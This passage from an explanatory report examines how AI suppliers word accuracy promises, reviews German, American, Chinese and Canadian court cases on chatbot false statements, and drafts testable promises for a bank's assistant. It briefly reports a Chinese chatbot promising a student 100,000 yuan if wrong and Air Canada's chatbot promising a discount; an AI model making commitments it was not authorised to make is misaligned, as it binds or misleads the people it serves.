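Suppliers make their firmest promises about narrow technical functions and offer vaguer assurances or warnings about whole answers. Security Management reports, for example, that Google said the "overwhelming majority" of its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, provide accurate information. According to a judge quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), ChatGPT repeatedly warned one user that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information".

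| Supplier | Wording | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, citations | Valid pointers to the supplied documents | A pointer to a passage that doesn't exist |
| Rasa, default settings | Zero hallucination | An invented sentence in a reply |
| AWS, logic checks | "Up to 99% accuracy" | Nothing, since "up to" sets no minimum |
| Google, AI Overviews | An "overwhelming majority" are accurate | Unclear, since there is no figure |
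| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Answers may be inaccurate | Nothing, since this is a warning |

A bank can't base a promise to its customers on the last three. Even the first two cover only part of a product, so the bank still has to test the whole assistant.

### Who is responsible for a false answer

The German case most like the bank's involved a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot answered questions and booked appointments. A user asked whether the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were, and in later answers gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the clinic had never claimed otherwise on its web pages.

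The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on 12 May 2026 in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which published the judgment. The court treated the chatbot as a technical means the clinic used to communicate with customers, so the chatbot's statements were the clinic's own commercial conduct. The clinic argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. The court found no evidence for this and said that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

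After the complaint, the clinic added a prompt instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court reasoned that the clinic could have made such an easy fix before launch, since patients were bound to ask about qualifications. A bank should likewise expect questions about fees and refunds. Fixes also need testing, because a filter like the clinic's could block a true statement about a colleague who is a specialist. The court left open whether the result would differ if a user provoked the false answer with a leading question, and it allowed an appeal.

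Sixteen days later, a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews. When someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "fraud scheme", the overview described the publisher as known for disreputable practices. Some of its claims appeared in none of the pages it cited. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court held Google directly responsible because its system had composed the statements. The court did not accept the AI label or the links to sources as an excuse, since a casual reader would take the overview as a complete answer. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google has announced an appeal.

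Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these decisions as part of a trend in Germany. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could be liable for false overviews, although it rejected the claim before it. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false statement that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

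Warnings mattered more in an American case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed Walters's claim against OpenAI in May 2025. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages. The journalist had seen several warnings and had concluded that the statement was false.

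In China, a chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the student's claim, according to Cai in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*. The court held that the promise did not bind the provider, that the provider had given warnings and taken precautions, and that the student had suffered no actual harm.

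These cases may have come out differently because the claimants sought different remedies. Walters and the student sought compensation, while the claimants in Hamm and Munich wanted the false statements to stop. A warning may help a company defend against a claim for damages without protecting it from an order to correct its system. This reading is tentative because there are so few cases and they come from such different legal systems. American law is also unsettled. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to end a defamation case brought by the activist Robby Starbuck. That decision did not settle whether Google is liable.

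An invented refund rule would probably put the bank in a weaker position than the Chinese provider, because the rule concerns the bank's own fees. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) describes an earlier Canadian case in which Air Canada was held responsible for a discount its chatbot promised, even though the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity".

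### A promise for the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 1,000 random customer questions. The assistant declines 120 of them, and three of its answers contain a statement that neither the tariff nor the ledger supports. The bank could then word its promise like this:

| Part of the service | Defensible | Indefensible |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and charges | "We copy these figures from your account records at the time shown. If we can't reach the records, we show no figure." | "Our AI always knows your balance." |
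| Quoted rules | "We copy quoted rules word for word from the tariff dated 1 November 2026. The assistant may pick a rule that doesn't answer your question." | "Every answer is based on trusted information." |
| Explanations | "AI writes the explanations. We tested it on 1,000 customer questions in November 2026. It declined 120, and three answers contained a statement that our tariff and records did not support." | "Our assistant is 99.9% hallucination-free." |
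| Mistakes | "If a wrong answer about our fees costs you money, tell us and we will refund the loss." | "AI can make mistakes, so we accept no responsibility for its answers." |

The first two promises describe what the code does, so the bank can back them with a code review and automated comparisons, as long as the model never retypes the values.

In its promise about explanations, the bank reports a test result. In a technical note for regulators or business customers, it could add that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.8% of responses to similar questions contain an unsupported statement. At 10,000 questions a day, that limit allows up to 80 faulty answers. If that is too many for the bank, it can replace the most common explanations with text written by staff.

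The "99.9%" slogan could come from the same test if the bank counted claims instead of answers. If each of the 880 answers had 18 claims and the three faulty ones each had one unsupported claim, 99.98% of the claims would be supported.

The refund promise may go further than the courts require, but the bank controls whether the promise is kept. The test result applies only to the version tested. When the bank changes the model, the prompt or the tariff, it should remove the result from the website, repeat the test and publish the new result.
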